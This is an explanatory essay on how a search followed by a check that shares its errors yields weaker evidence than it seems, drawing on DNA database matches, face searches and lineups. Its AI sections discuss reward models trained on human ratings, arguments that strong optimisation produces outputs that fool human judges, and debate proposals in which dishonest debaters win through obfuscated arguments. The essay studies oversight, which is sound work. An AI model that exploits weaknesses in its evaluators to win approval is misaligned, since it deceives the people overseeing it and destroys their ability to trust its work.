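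The judge did not let the defence tell the jury about Baker, the 1 in 3 figure, or how police had found Puckett. He called the 1 in 3 figure "essentially irrelevant", and Balding and Donnelly's argument supports him. It is the number of coincidental matches to expect if the culprit isn't in the database, and is easy to mistake for the probability that Puckett was innocent. Hiding the cold hit is harder to defend, because jurors who don't know that a suspect came from a database may assume that police had some other reason to test him, and so start with prior odds that are much too high.

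*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) suggests that Balding is right when the population multiplied by p is far below one, as in DNA cases, and that Stockmarr is right when it is far above one, as in mass surveillance. This product is a useful guide to when a match is convincing by itself, but it doesn't show which likelihood ratio is correct, because both give the same posterior odds in either situation. A DNA case can also fall into the second group if the sample is damaged. In Puckett's case, the product was about nine.

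### Coincidental matches in Arizona

These calculations depend on p, and a discovery in Arizona made some people doubt the official estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of 'matches'* (2008) reports that Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, noticed in 2001 that two felons matched at nine of 13 markers. One was black and the other white, so they were probably not related. The FBI estimated the odds of unrelated people sharing those markers at 1 in 113 billion. A later search of the whole database, which held 65,493 profiles according to DNA-VIEW's *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, found 122 pairs that matched at nine markers, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12. The pairs that matched at 11 and 12 markers turned out to be relatives.

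Most of these matches are less surprising than they look, because Troyer compared every profile with every other. In the birthday paradox, a guest at a party of 100 people has about a 1 in 4 chance of sharing a birthday with anyone else there, but at least two guests almost certainly share one, because there are 4,950 pairs. Arizona's database contains about 2.1 billion pairs. Each pair could also match at any nine of the 13 markers, and there are 715 ways to choose nine.

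*DNA Matching and the Birthday Paradox* (2008) quotes an essay that assumes two people have a 7.5 percent chance of matching at any one marker. Their chance of matching at nine particular markers is 1 in 13 billion. But their chance of matching at exactly nine of 13 markers is about 1 in 25 million, so we should expect about 84 such matches among the 2.1 billion pairs in a database. If police instead searched that database for one culprit's nine-marker profile, the chance of a false hit would be about 1 in 200,000.

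The same assumption predicts about three pairs that match at ten markers, while the search found 20. Steven Myers, an analyst at California's justice department, calculated that about 100 of the 144 matches should be expected. Relatives in the database may explain many of the rest, since siblings share far more markers than strangers do. *Rarity of DNA Profiles* adds that even people who are not close relatives have common ancestors, which makes matches somewhat more likely. The Arizona results are therefore a reason to test the official estimates, but they don't show that the estimates are badly wrong. For someone in Puckett's position, even doubling p would cut the probability from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

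### Searches that always return someone

Balding and Donnelly's result also depends on the kind of search. If the culprit had not been in California's database, a search for the profile in Puckett's case would have returned nobody about 74 percent of the time, so getting a match was informative. A search for the most similar candidate, such as a face search, always returns somebody unless it has a minimum score, so the only evidence it provides is how similar the candidate is. It also doesn't rule out the other people in the database. An exact DNA search rules out anyone with a clear mismatch at one marker, barring laboratory error, but the second most similar face in a face search may still be the culprit's.

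DNA searches can work by similarity too. In *familial searching*, police look for a close relative of the culprit, who will share some of his markers but usually not all. Each person in the database gets a likelihood ratio for being a relative. *Forensic Identification* (2012) shows that, if everyone in the database is equally likely to be the relative, the results favour a relative being present only if the average ratio is above one. Suppose the top hit among 338,000 people has a ratio of 10,000 and everyone else's is close to zero. The average is about 0.03, so the search is evidence that the database doesn't contain a relative. In an exact search, the one person who matches has a ratio of 1/p and everyone else has zero, so the average is Stockmarr's 1/(np).

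This calculation is possible because geneticists can estimate how often relatives and strangers share each marker. Face searches and reward models produce scores without such estimates. To judge how strong the evidence from a high score is, someone has to measure how often wrong candidates reach that score.

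## What a second check adds when it shares errors with the search

Suppose that a checker says yes to a top hit with search score s. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a yes = odds after the search × P(accept | right, s) / P(accept | wrong, s)

The vertical bar means "given". The odds after the search already include the evidence from the score. We can safely replace the denominator with the checker's false acceptance rate on random wrong candidates, P(accept | wrong), only under conditional independence.

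Suppose the top hit of a face search is as likely to be right as wrong. The checker accepts 90 percent of right candidates, 1 percent of random wrong ones, and 30 percent of wrong top hits. In 200 such searches, about 100 top hits are right and 100 are wrong. She accepts 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so 75 percent of the hits she accepts (90 of 120) are right. If she accepted wrong top hits at the 1 percent rate, she would accept only one of them, and 98.9 percent of the hits she accepted (90 of 91) would be right.

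Testing her on random candidates would barely reveal the problem. If each search returns the best of 1,000, only about one random candidate in 1,000 looks as much like the culprit as a typical top hit. Accepting 30 percent of those lookalikes adds 0.03 percentage points to her overall false acceptance rate.

Dependence can also help the checker. A sharp photograph makes the culprit easier for both her and the software to recognize, so she may accept more than 90 percent of the culprits that the search ranks first. But the numerator can only rise from 90 to 100 percent, while the denominator in this example is 30 times higher than it seemed.

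Sharing errors with the search weakens the checker's rejections much less than her confirmations. If she says no, the probability that the top hit is right falls to 12.5 percent, compared with 9.2 percent if her errors were independent of the search. She can therefore still be quite useful to someone who mainly wants to weed out bad leads, even though her confirmation is weak evidence.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman applies the same ratio to whether a layperson should trust a claim more when a second expert endorses it. If the second expert blindly follows the first, the agreement adds nothing, even though the follower is as accurate as the leader. The same is true if the follower agrees only 80 or 40 percent of the time, so long as he is no more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes that a dependent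 opinion is always worthless. People may choose whom to follow because of a good track record, which would be evidence about the leader. But a checker who always accepts the software's choice because of its good record tells us nothing about the particular man it picked.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when nobody has measured the dependence between two experts, we should treat them as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties. Pollock's default seems even riskier after a search, because the search chose its candidate for looking right.

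### How much error the check inherits

Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no. As before, let the search score be V + D, where V is the candidate's true value and D is the search's error. A second measurement gives V + E, where E is its own error. If the two errors are Gaussian with equal variance and correlation ρ, the expected value of E given D is ρ × D. On average, the check therefore repeats a fraction ρ of the search's error on the top hit.

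In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 candidates scored 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 was error. The table shows what happens when someone measures it again.

| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | Expected second measurement | Error inherited from the search | Remaining uncertainty about true value (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.71 |

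A check whose errors have a correlation of 1 with the search's errors adds nothing, because the uncertainty is 0.71 with or without it. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the exaggeration remains in the second measurement. This is easier to miss because the second measurement is well below the first, which makes it look as though the check has removed the winner's curse.

A moderate correlation can also raise a false acceptance rate from 1 percent to 30 percent. Suppose that, among wrong candidates, the search score and the checker's impression both follow a Gaussian distribution, and she accepts the 1 percent of candidates who impress her most. If the correlation is 0.5, she will accept about 21 percent of top hits when the search returns the best of 1,000 wrong candidates, and about 55 percent when it returns the best of a million. The significant correlations that Parde and colleagues found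 between people and a neural network ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, which would give rates between 12 and 36 percent for the best of 1,000. These figures assume that the relationship is the same for extreme candidates as for ordinary ones, but it could be stronger or weaker for extreme ones.

### Where shared errors come from

A check shares errors with the search most directly when both use the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) describe how this happens in brain imaging in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A scanner typically records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called *voxels*. Researchers often select the voxels that seem to respond to whatever they are studying, then analyse only those. If they use the same data for both steps, any chance fluctuations that helped a voxel get selected also count as evidence for their hypothesis. This mistake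 is called *circular analysis* or *double dipping*.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be using scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all of the scanning runs, then trained a program to recognize patterns of activity in the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The program appeared to identify both the task and the type of object with more than 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. But it did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. The even-numbered runs weren't an independent test because the researchers had already used them to choose the voxels.

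Selecting voxels without using the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 percent and remained statistically significant. The circular analysis had made the spurious effect of task look as convincing as the real effect of object type.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They found the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison found a false difference in 20 of 100 simulations, though the test's expected rate was 5 percent. Voxels with noise that raised their signal during A were more likely to be selected,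 which made A look stronger than B.

Of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often be small or irrelevant to the main claim. The mistake also occurs outside imaging. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in how often neurons fire, and then divide the neurons by their initial activity. Activity will tend to rise in the neurons that started low even if nothing has happened, because some of them were low only by chance.

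New data don't remove errors that arise because the check relies on the same features as the search. If a detective takes a fresh photograph of the top hit, he avoids errors caused by bad lighting in the old mugshot. But an innocent man who looks like the thief will look like him in the new photograph too. Similarly, Arbuzov points out that when a language model grades pairs of answers, swapping their order cancels its bias toward whichever comes first, but not its bias toward longer answers.

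Errors can also spread because the checker knows the search result. If she knows that the software ranked a man first, she may see a stronger resemblance than she otherwise would. Even a perfectly rational checker may decide more accurately by taking the software's score into account, but her yes then already reflects that score. If we multiplied the odds by both her yes and the score, we would count the score twice. Blind verification, in which the checker doesn't know the earlier conclusion, avoids both problems.

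A check can still be useful when the checker already knows the result. Goldman describes a second expert who listens to the first one's reasons, looks for objections the first had not considered, and agrees only after answering them. Her agreement is evidence to the extent that she would have noticed if the first expert had been wrong.

Finally, developers may *train the search on the checker's judgments*, as they do when they train a reward model on human ratings and then ask people to approve the answers it ranks highest. In Arbuzov's model of decision systems, an evaluator who judges at two stages brings the same bias to both. A reward model can have this effect even though no person judges at the first stage. The more closely it imitates the raters, the more of their mistakes it reproduces, and the less their later approval adds. Using different people for the final approval removes individual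 quirks but not the preferences that most people share.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, explain that shared evidence, direct communication and similar training can all produce the same correlation between two sources. So we can't tell from the correlation alone whether to collect new data, hide the first result from the checker or find a checker with a different background. They also report that laypeople tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence but seem better at allowing for shared backgrounds.

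### What several checkers are worth

If one check leaves too much doubt, the obvious response is to add more. The average of k independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k instead. The k checkers are therefore worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low".

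Arbuzov gives a more extreme example, in which twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 independent ones. Averaging their scores still reduces the random noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel's scores are therefore much more consistent than one evaluator's but almost as biased, and the consistency may give people too much confidence in them.

The formula includes only the correlation among the checkers' errors. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with the search's error, we should count the search as a ninth measurement. Nine measurements are worth 1.8 independent ones, and the search already provided one, so the eight checkers together add 0.8, which is less than a single checker would add if its errors were independent of the search's.

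Yes-or-no votes can be even worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most checkers tend to give. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that, when enough candidates are available, a majority vote makes accepted answers less likely to be right if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

To apply the condition to the face search, suppose that 40 percent of wrong top hits are close look-alikes that each checker accepts 75 percent of the time, and that no checker accepts the other 60 percent. A single checker then accepts 30 percent of wrong top hits, as before. A large panel that decides by majority accepts nearly all the look-alikes, which make up 40 percent of wrong top hits. It also accepts nearly all the right top hits, while a single checker accepts 90 percent of them. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from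 3 to 2.5, and the probability that an accepted man is the culprit falls from 75 to 71 percent.

Requiring unanimity would work better in this case. If nine checkers must all agree, they accept 39 percent of right top hits and only 3 percent of wrong ones, which raises the probability to 93 percent, but they also reject most of the culprits. If every checker always accepted the look-alikes, no voting rule would help. Real judges can come close to this. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

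### Jury theorems

The classic argument for adding people is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98 percent of the time. That share approaches 100 percent as the jury grows. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) extends the theorem to correlated votes, provided the average correlation is low enough.

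Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors' votes are not independent, even if the jurors never speak to each other. They all see the same evidence, and it can mislead all of them, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty, but the first ten jurors vote to acquit. We would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well.

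In their model, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even an enormous jury will be wrong in one case out of ten. Likewise, a hundred skilled examiners comparing the same two photographs can establish only what the photographs suggest.

A large search makes this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people may be right most of the time overall but wrong most of the time in misleading cases. An ordinary jury gets whatever mix of cases the police bring to court, but a search that misses the culprit returns the innocent person with the most misleading evidence against them. A jury's average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on top hits, and if most jurors are wrong about a case, adding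 more like them makes a wrong verdict more likely.

### When repeating the same test helps

Independent evidence isn't always stronger. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann consider an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or broken, in which case it gives positive results at random. They ask whether a second positive result is more convincing from the same instrument or from a separate one.

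Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an instrument works, and a broken one gives a positive result 10 percent of the time. Two positive results from the same instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 26, compared with about 12 for two from separate instruments. A broken instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. In general, if r is the chance that an instrument works and a is the chance that a broken one gives a positive result, separate instruments give stronger evidence only if 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1.

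This depends on a broken instrument making a fresh random error each time. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) shows that separate sources are again better if unreliable ones are systematically biased. A check after a search is closer to this case, because a face comparison that wrongly favours an innocent man for looking like the thief will probably do so every time. But Claveau also found that making sources more independent doesn't always strengthen the evidence. Claveau and Grenier later called the idea that varied evidence is stronger an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

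### Independence and accuracy

A weak independent check can be more useful than a strong dependent one. Suppose the thief left a footprint, and the police can compare its size with the top hit's shoes. This test accepts 90 percent of right candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones, because many men wear that size. On random candidates, its likelihood ratio is 9, compared with 90 for the checker who looks at faces. But men who resemble the thief are not much more likely than other men to share his shoe size. For the top hit of a face search, the footprint's ratio is therefore still about 9, while the checker's has fallen to 3. Starting from even odds, a matching footprint raises the probability that the top hit is right to 90 percent, while the checker's yes raises it to only 75 percent.

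To be useful, a second check must be accurate as well as independent. A coin toss is independent of every search but provides no evidence about whether the top hit is right. Even an accurate, independent check may not be enough if the top hit was very unlikely to be right in the first place. Suppose police search a small local database for a culprit who could live anywhere in the country, using an image so blurred that the top hit has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being him. Even if the checker's 1 percent false acceptance rate did apply to top hits, her yes would raise the probability to just 8 percent. A second yes of the same strength, independent of both the search and the first check, would raise it to 89 percent.

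## Whether human judgment can withstand a search aimed at it

A face search may happen to return a man who fools the witness, but it isn't designed to find one. Training an AI system to write answers that people rate highly comes much closer to a search for answers that fool them, because exploiting any weakness in their judgment is a way to earn higher ratings. In a comment under *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a strong enough search of this sort will defeat any human judge. He imagines an AI that writes sentences and a person who scores each one from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems.

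Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI can't tamper with the scores and wants only a high one. The weak point is then the person giving the scores, whose ability to recognize good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". That ability evolved among humans, where it had to cope with persuaders of ordinary human intelligence, and there was little selection pressure for anything better. An AI whose sentences score higher than a human writer's must be searching harder for high scores than the human does. The harder search would make the AI useful, but it also takes the judge outside the conditions in which her judgment evolved.

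Yudkowsky expects the judge's errors to be far larger for some kinds of sentence than for others, and a wider search is more likely to reach the kinds with large errors. Early web search engines ranked pages partly by how often they contained a keyword. This worked while pages that repeated "omelet" were mostly about omelets, but once advertisers could profit from a high rank, they filled unrelated sales pages with the word. He sees the same pattern in computer security. Random input might not break into a particular program once in the lifetime of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program can construct an input that does. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore very weak evidence that the program is secure.

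This is a good reason to think human judgment has a limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. The evolutionary argument also concerns a person judging alone, while people who take a question seriously can run experiments and consult rivals of whoever is trying to persuade them. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky and replied that this was one reason to work on debate, which might let people evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped it would work long enough to help researchers find something better.

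### When to stop searching

How much search human judgment can withstand depends partly on how rare convincing fakes are. Suppose people could inspect descriptions of possible futures and bring about the one they liked best. A terrible future might look better than any good one, because puppets could spend all their time convincing observers that they were happy, while people who are really happy don't.

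Suppose one future in a million is good, one in a billion is a fake that looks even better, and all the others look bad. A search of 10 million futures will contain about ten good ones and has a 1 percent chance of containing a fake. A search of a trillion will contain about 1,000 fakes, and one of them will rank first. If people instead accept the first future that looks good, the chance that it is a fake is 1 in 1,001, no matter how many more they could have inspected.

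Stopping early works here because good futures outnumber convincing fakes by 1,000 to 1 and nobody designed the futures to pass inspection. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that among AI safety proposals, convincing fakes greatly outnumber good ones.

### Counting convincing proposals

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. Wentworth objected that selecting ideas that look promising to a reviewer also selects ideas that fool the reviewer.

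He argues that nearly all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal are bad. To actually be good, a document must meet a further, complicated condition, and such a condition typically rules out all but a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

Another commenter illustrated this with made-up figures. If 2^200 short texts look like promising proposals and 2^100 of them are correct, a promising text picked at random has about one chance in 10^30 of being correct. More careful reviewers would reject more of the incorrect texts, but even if five years of study by a leading researcher left only 2^150 convincing ones, the chance would still be about one in 10^15.

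A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that this applies equally to proposals by people. Most possible train timetables that would look right to a passenger contain wrong times, but the one at the station is usually right because its author didn't choose at random among convincing timetables. Wentworth answered that human authors can examine their own thinking, and that a whole thought process is harder for a person to fake than a finished document. An AI might think so differently from us that it could more easily produce a humanlike explanation than reason that way.

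We therefore can't infer from the count alone how often a proposal will be wrong, but the count does show how much depends on the proposer. If an AI selects only for approval, nothing in its search favours the rare proposals that are also correct.

Some researchers conclude that the mistake is building a system whose only aim is a high grade. A man deciding how to spend an afternoon with his brother might think of five plans and choose the one that sounds most fun. He doesn't search for a plan that would trick him into overrating it, because he wants to have fun, not just expect it. An AI that cared about doing good research would have no reason to look for flaws in its reviewers. On this view, making the grader smarter is a poor solution, since a smarter proposer could find new ways to exploit it.

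This seems right about what to aim for, but developers would still need a reliable check. They currently shape a model's aims largely by grading its behaviour, and they would have to find out whether a model that appears to care about good research really does.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's plan relies on checking work being easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he calls this a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. Puzzles are the clearest case. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a solution. Leike gives a less clear-cut example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in a large program, but if a language model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding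 it.

Confirming one bug is also much easier than confirming that there are no others, which someone needs to know before relying on the program. Checking something can even be harder than producing it. A programmer can easily write a program that is certain to finish running, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will finish.

A reviewer can avoid this problem by rejecting anything she doesn't understand and asking for another candidate. One participant in the discussion of Leike's post argued that she can reject many good proposals as long as she accepts almost no bad ones, because an AI can always write more. He still doubted that people could meet this standard for alignment research without AI assistance. Strictness helps only if it excludes a larger share of the bad proposals than of the good ones.

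The participants also disagreed about cryptography. One thought it obvious that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Another replied that cryptographers had spent far more effort learning to recognize good ciphers, by discovering ways to attack bad ones, than designing the widely used cipher AES. He guessed that the design took about a tenth as much effort, and noted that nobody has proved AES secure even now. Both could be right, since checking one more cipher takes fairly little effort once a field has learned how. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns AI systems that might find attacks no field has learned to expect.

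The reply to Wentworth also argues that if an evaluation is short, fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work. If it is long, and critics as well informed as the author keep pointing out holes, doing good work may soon become easier, though the reply adds that this depends on the kind of work. For example, a fake bridge design might survive ten minutes with an engineer, but making it survive months of calculations by rival engineers could take more skill than designing a sound bridge.

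In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers which kinds of work people can evaluate. He is fairly optimistic about work that people can check with formal methods such as mathematical proof, and about experimental research, because a wrong interpretation tends to make predictions that later experiments contradict. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as an overall argument that a future AI system will be safe, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. In fields that work this way, such as philosophy, disagreements often last a very long time. But he thinks experimental research by AI systems could do much to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research.

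Carlsmith's optimism is mainly about AIs that are roughly as good at research as the best humans, and he first analyses the case where they aren't deliberately deceiving anyone and then the case where they are. Yudkowsky is describing a much stronger search. Leike himself told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. People's success at checking these models' work is therefore weak evidence that they could check the work of much stronger ones.

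### How debate is supposed to help

If people are good at confirming flaws but bad at finding them, an AI could find the flaws for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this. As Filan (2021) explains in an interview with the researcher Beth Barnes, debate is also a way of training AI systems. Two models debate the answer to a question, and a person judges which side won. Training rewards the winner, so each model learns to search for flaws in the other's arguments as hard as the other searches for ways to persuade the judge.

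Suppose one AI states the total of a company's million receipts, and the judge has no time to add them up. A second AI says the total is wrong. The judge asks the first to state a total for each half of the pile. If the overall total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one of those totals must be wrong. The second AI picks that half, the first splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single receipt. The judge looks at it and decides which AI was lying. If she had instead inspected one receipt at random, and only one was misreported, she would have had a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

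Irving, Christiano and Amodei use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show how much debate between AIs could add. Suppose the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning that her time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. If a single AI gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. If two AIs debate, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

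Board games show where debate's extra power comes from. A written proof that White can force a win from some position within 50 moves has to cover every possible reply by Black, so it could be too long for anyone to read. But two debaters who play perfectly can play the game out, one as White and the other as Black, and the judge only has to see who wins. A debate about any PSPACE problem can take a similar form, with each debater choosing the best moves for their own side.

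The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could require enormous computation, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step. It also applies to questions with a precise mathematical form. Whether a company should change its strategy is a less precise question, and a single piece of evidence, such as a receipt, probably wouldn't settle it, though a debate might still narrow it to a point small enough for a manager to judge.

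### Flaws that neither side can find

The second AI in the receipts example knew which half of the pile was wrong. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when a debater doesn't know where the error is. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can locate. The dishonest debater only has to produce an argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the flaw, and can do this without knowing where the flaw is.

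For example, suppose the debaters are given a 600-digit number, the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and offers to divide each half further. Her opponent knows that she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But he has to say which half contains a factor, and he doesn't know, so he has to guess at every split. After about 1,000 splits, the judge divides the number by the one remaining candidate, finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for the dishonest debater.

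Questioning the dishonest debater more closely doesn't help, since she doesn't know the factors either. In this case, the honest debater could explain the test to the judge. On other questions, an AI might know from patterns in a vast amount of data that a conclusion is false, but have no short argument against it.

If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims it has a flaw but can't find it, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, even a sound one, by making that claim. The PSPACE result rules out this problem only by assuming the debaters have enough computing power to find the factors.

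### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose different debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how probable each one is, not identify which of them is false. The prover then disputes these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to one of the smaller claims. This repeats until the debate reaches a claim that the judge can check.

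With the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that a factor exists and that he has no idea which half of the range contains it. To beat him, the prover would have to show that one half is more likely, which she can't do without knowing something about the factors. Neither of them knows where the factors are, which made him lose under the old rules but keeps her from winning under the new ones.

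Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with computation comparable to the opponent's. Their proof requires true answers to have *stable* supporting arguments, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims wouldn't change the conclusion much. Suppose a true answer depends on 100 independent steps that must all hold. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99 percent, the probability that they all hold is only 37 percent. The prover may be unable to show that any one step should have a higher probability, so she can lose even though she is right. An argument from the average of 100 measurements is much more stable, because if each measurement is off by 1 percent, the average is off by no more than 1 percent.

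The new rules therefore exclude some sound arguments along with the obfuscated ones. This may matter, because nobody has shown that most important truths also have stable arguments. Many mathematical proofs are long chains in which every step must hold, though a computer can check them exactly if someone writes them in a suitable formal language. The proof about prover-estimator debate still depends on the judge's answers at the end.

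### Two searches and one judge

An opponent searches for errors because they gain from finding them, which a second look by the same judge can't replace. But both debaters are also searching for whatever will convince the judge. Suppose the judge in the receipts example misreads one receipt in 1,000. That is reliable by ordinary standards, but she would still misread about 1,000 of a million receipts. A dishonest debater who knows her weaknesses will misreport one of those. The opponent will direct the judge to that receipt, and she will misread it and side with the liar. The debate leaves the judge only one receipt to check, but her average error rate no longer applies because the debaters chose which one.

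The honest debater can respond, for instance by producing the bank record of the same payment. How well this works depends on whether the judge's weaknesses help both sides equally. In a simple model, the judge's impression of an argument is its merit plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Honest arguments have a merit of 1 and dishonest ones a merit of 0. If a dishonest AI argues alone and the judge accepts any argument she rates above 2, a single argument succeeds about 2 percent of the time, but the best of 1,000 practically always succeeds.

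Now suppose two AIs argue for opposite answers. Each knows which of its own arguments will impress the judge most, and she sides with whichever AI impresses her more. In some cases she is also prejudiced against the true answer, which lowers her rating of every argument for it by 2 points.

| Arguments the honest debater can choose from | Arguments the dishonest debater can choose from | Prejudice against the true answer | Honest debater wins |
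|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 2% |

When both debaters search equally hard and the judge has no prejudice, more searching makes the judge more accurate. The largest of 1,000 errors is about the same size for each debater, so the errors nearly cancel and the difference in merit decides the result. This fits what Khan and colleagues found when two models argued for opposite answers.

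The advantage disappears if the honest debater has far fewer arguments to choose from. That could happen because she has to stick to the facts while her opponent can make things up, although the model leaves out her chance to expose the falsehoods. Her opponent might also be more capable.

Unlike chance errors, prejudice does more harm when both sides have more arguments. The chance errors still cancel, but the prejudice remains and outweighs the difference in merit. A judge who finds the true answer too strange to believe will therefore reject it more consistently after a debate between two excellent debaters than after one between two poor ones. Developers could look for such prejudices by staging debates on questions whose answers they already know, but they would have to assume that the judge has no other prejudices about the questions nobody can answer yet.

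## Experiments with face searches and police lineups

### How a lineup tests a witness

If police show a witness one photograph and ask whether it is the culprit, the witness can easily guess which answer they hope for. A lineup hides that answer by placing the suspect among fillers, people the police know are innocent. A witness who can't remember the culprit but picks somebody anyway will usually pick a filler, and the police will know it was a mistake. In field studies covering 6,734 identification attempts, witnesses picked a filler 24 percent of the time, according to Fitzgerald's *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026). With five fillers in a lineup, that is roughly 5 percent for each, so an innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do would be picked about as often as any one of them.

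The officer should also tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Under *double-blind administration*, the officer doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect, so can't accidentally reveal it. The witness then states how confident she is before anyone tells her whether she picked the suspect.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes a lineup that went wrong on several of these points. After a sexual assault on a 16-year-old, the victim and a passerby said the attacker was white, brown-haired and about 25, with a goatee. Three of the five fillers were clean-shaven, and the officer who showed the photographs knew the suspect was Uriah Courtney. The victim picked Courtney but said she was only 60 percent sure. By the trial she was certain, and the jury convicted him. DNA evidence cleared him after he had served eight years.

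Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if he doesn't stand out. Researchers often check this with *mock witnesses*, people who never saw the crime. They read the culprit's description and guess which person in the lineup is the suspect. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* that a six-person lineup is fair if one sixth of the mock witnesses pick the suspect. Courtney's lineup would probably have failed this test. Unfair lineups make witnesses more willing to pick the suspect, and the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with ‘Unfair’ Lineups* that they can also make witnesses worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

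### Why a lookalike defeats the fillers

Suppose the culprit is not in a lineup of six, and 40 percent of witnesses pick somebody anyway. An ordinary innocent suspect gets one sixth of those picks, which is 6.7 percent of all witnesses. A lookalike whom the police found with a face search might get half of the picks, or 20 percent of all witnesses. The figure would be higher if he was also picked by some witnesses who would otherwise have picked nobody.

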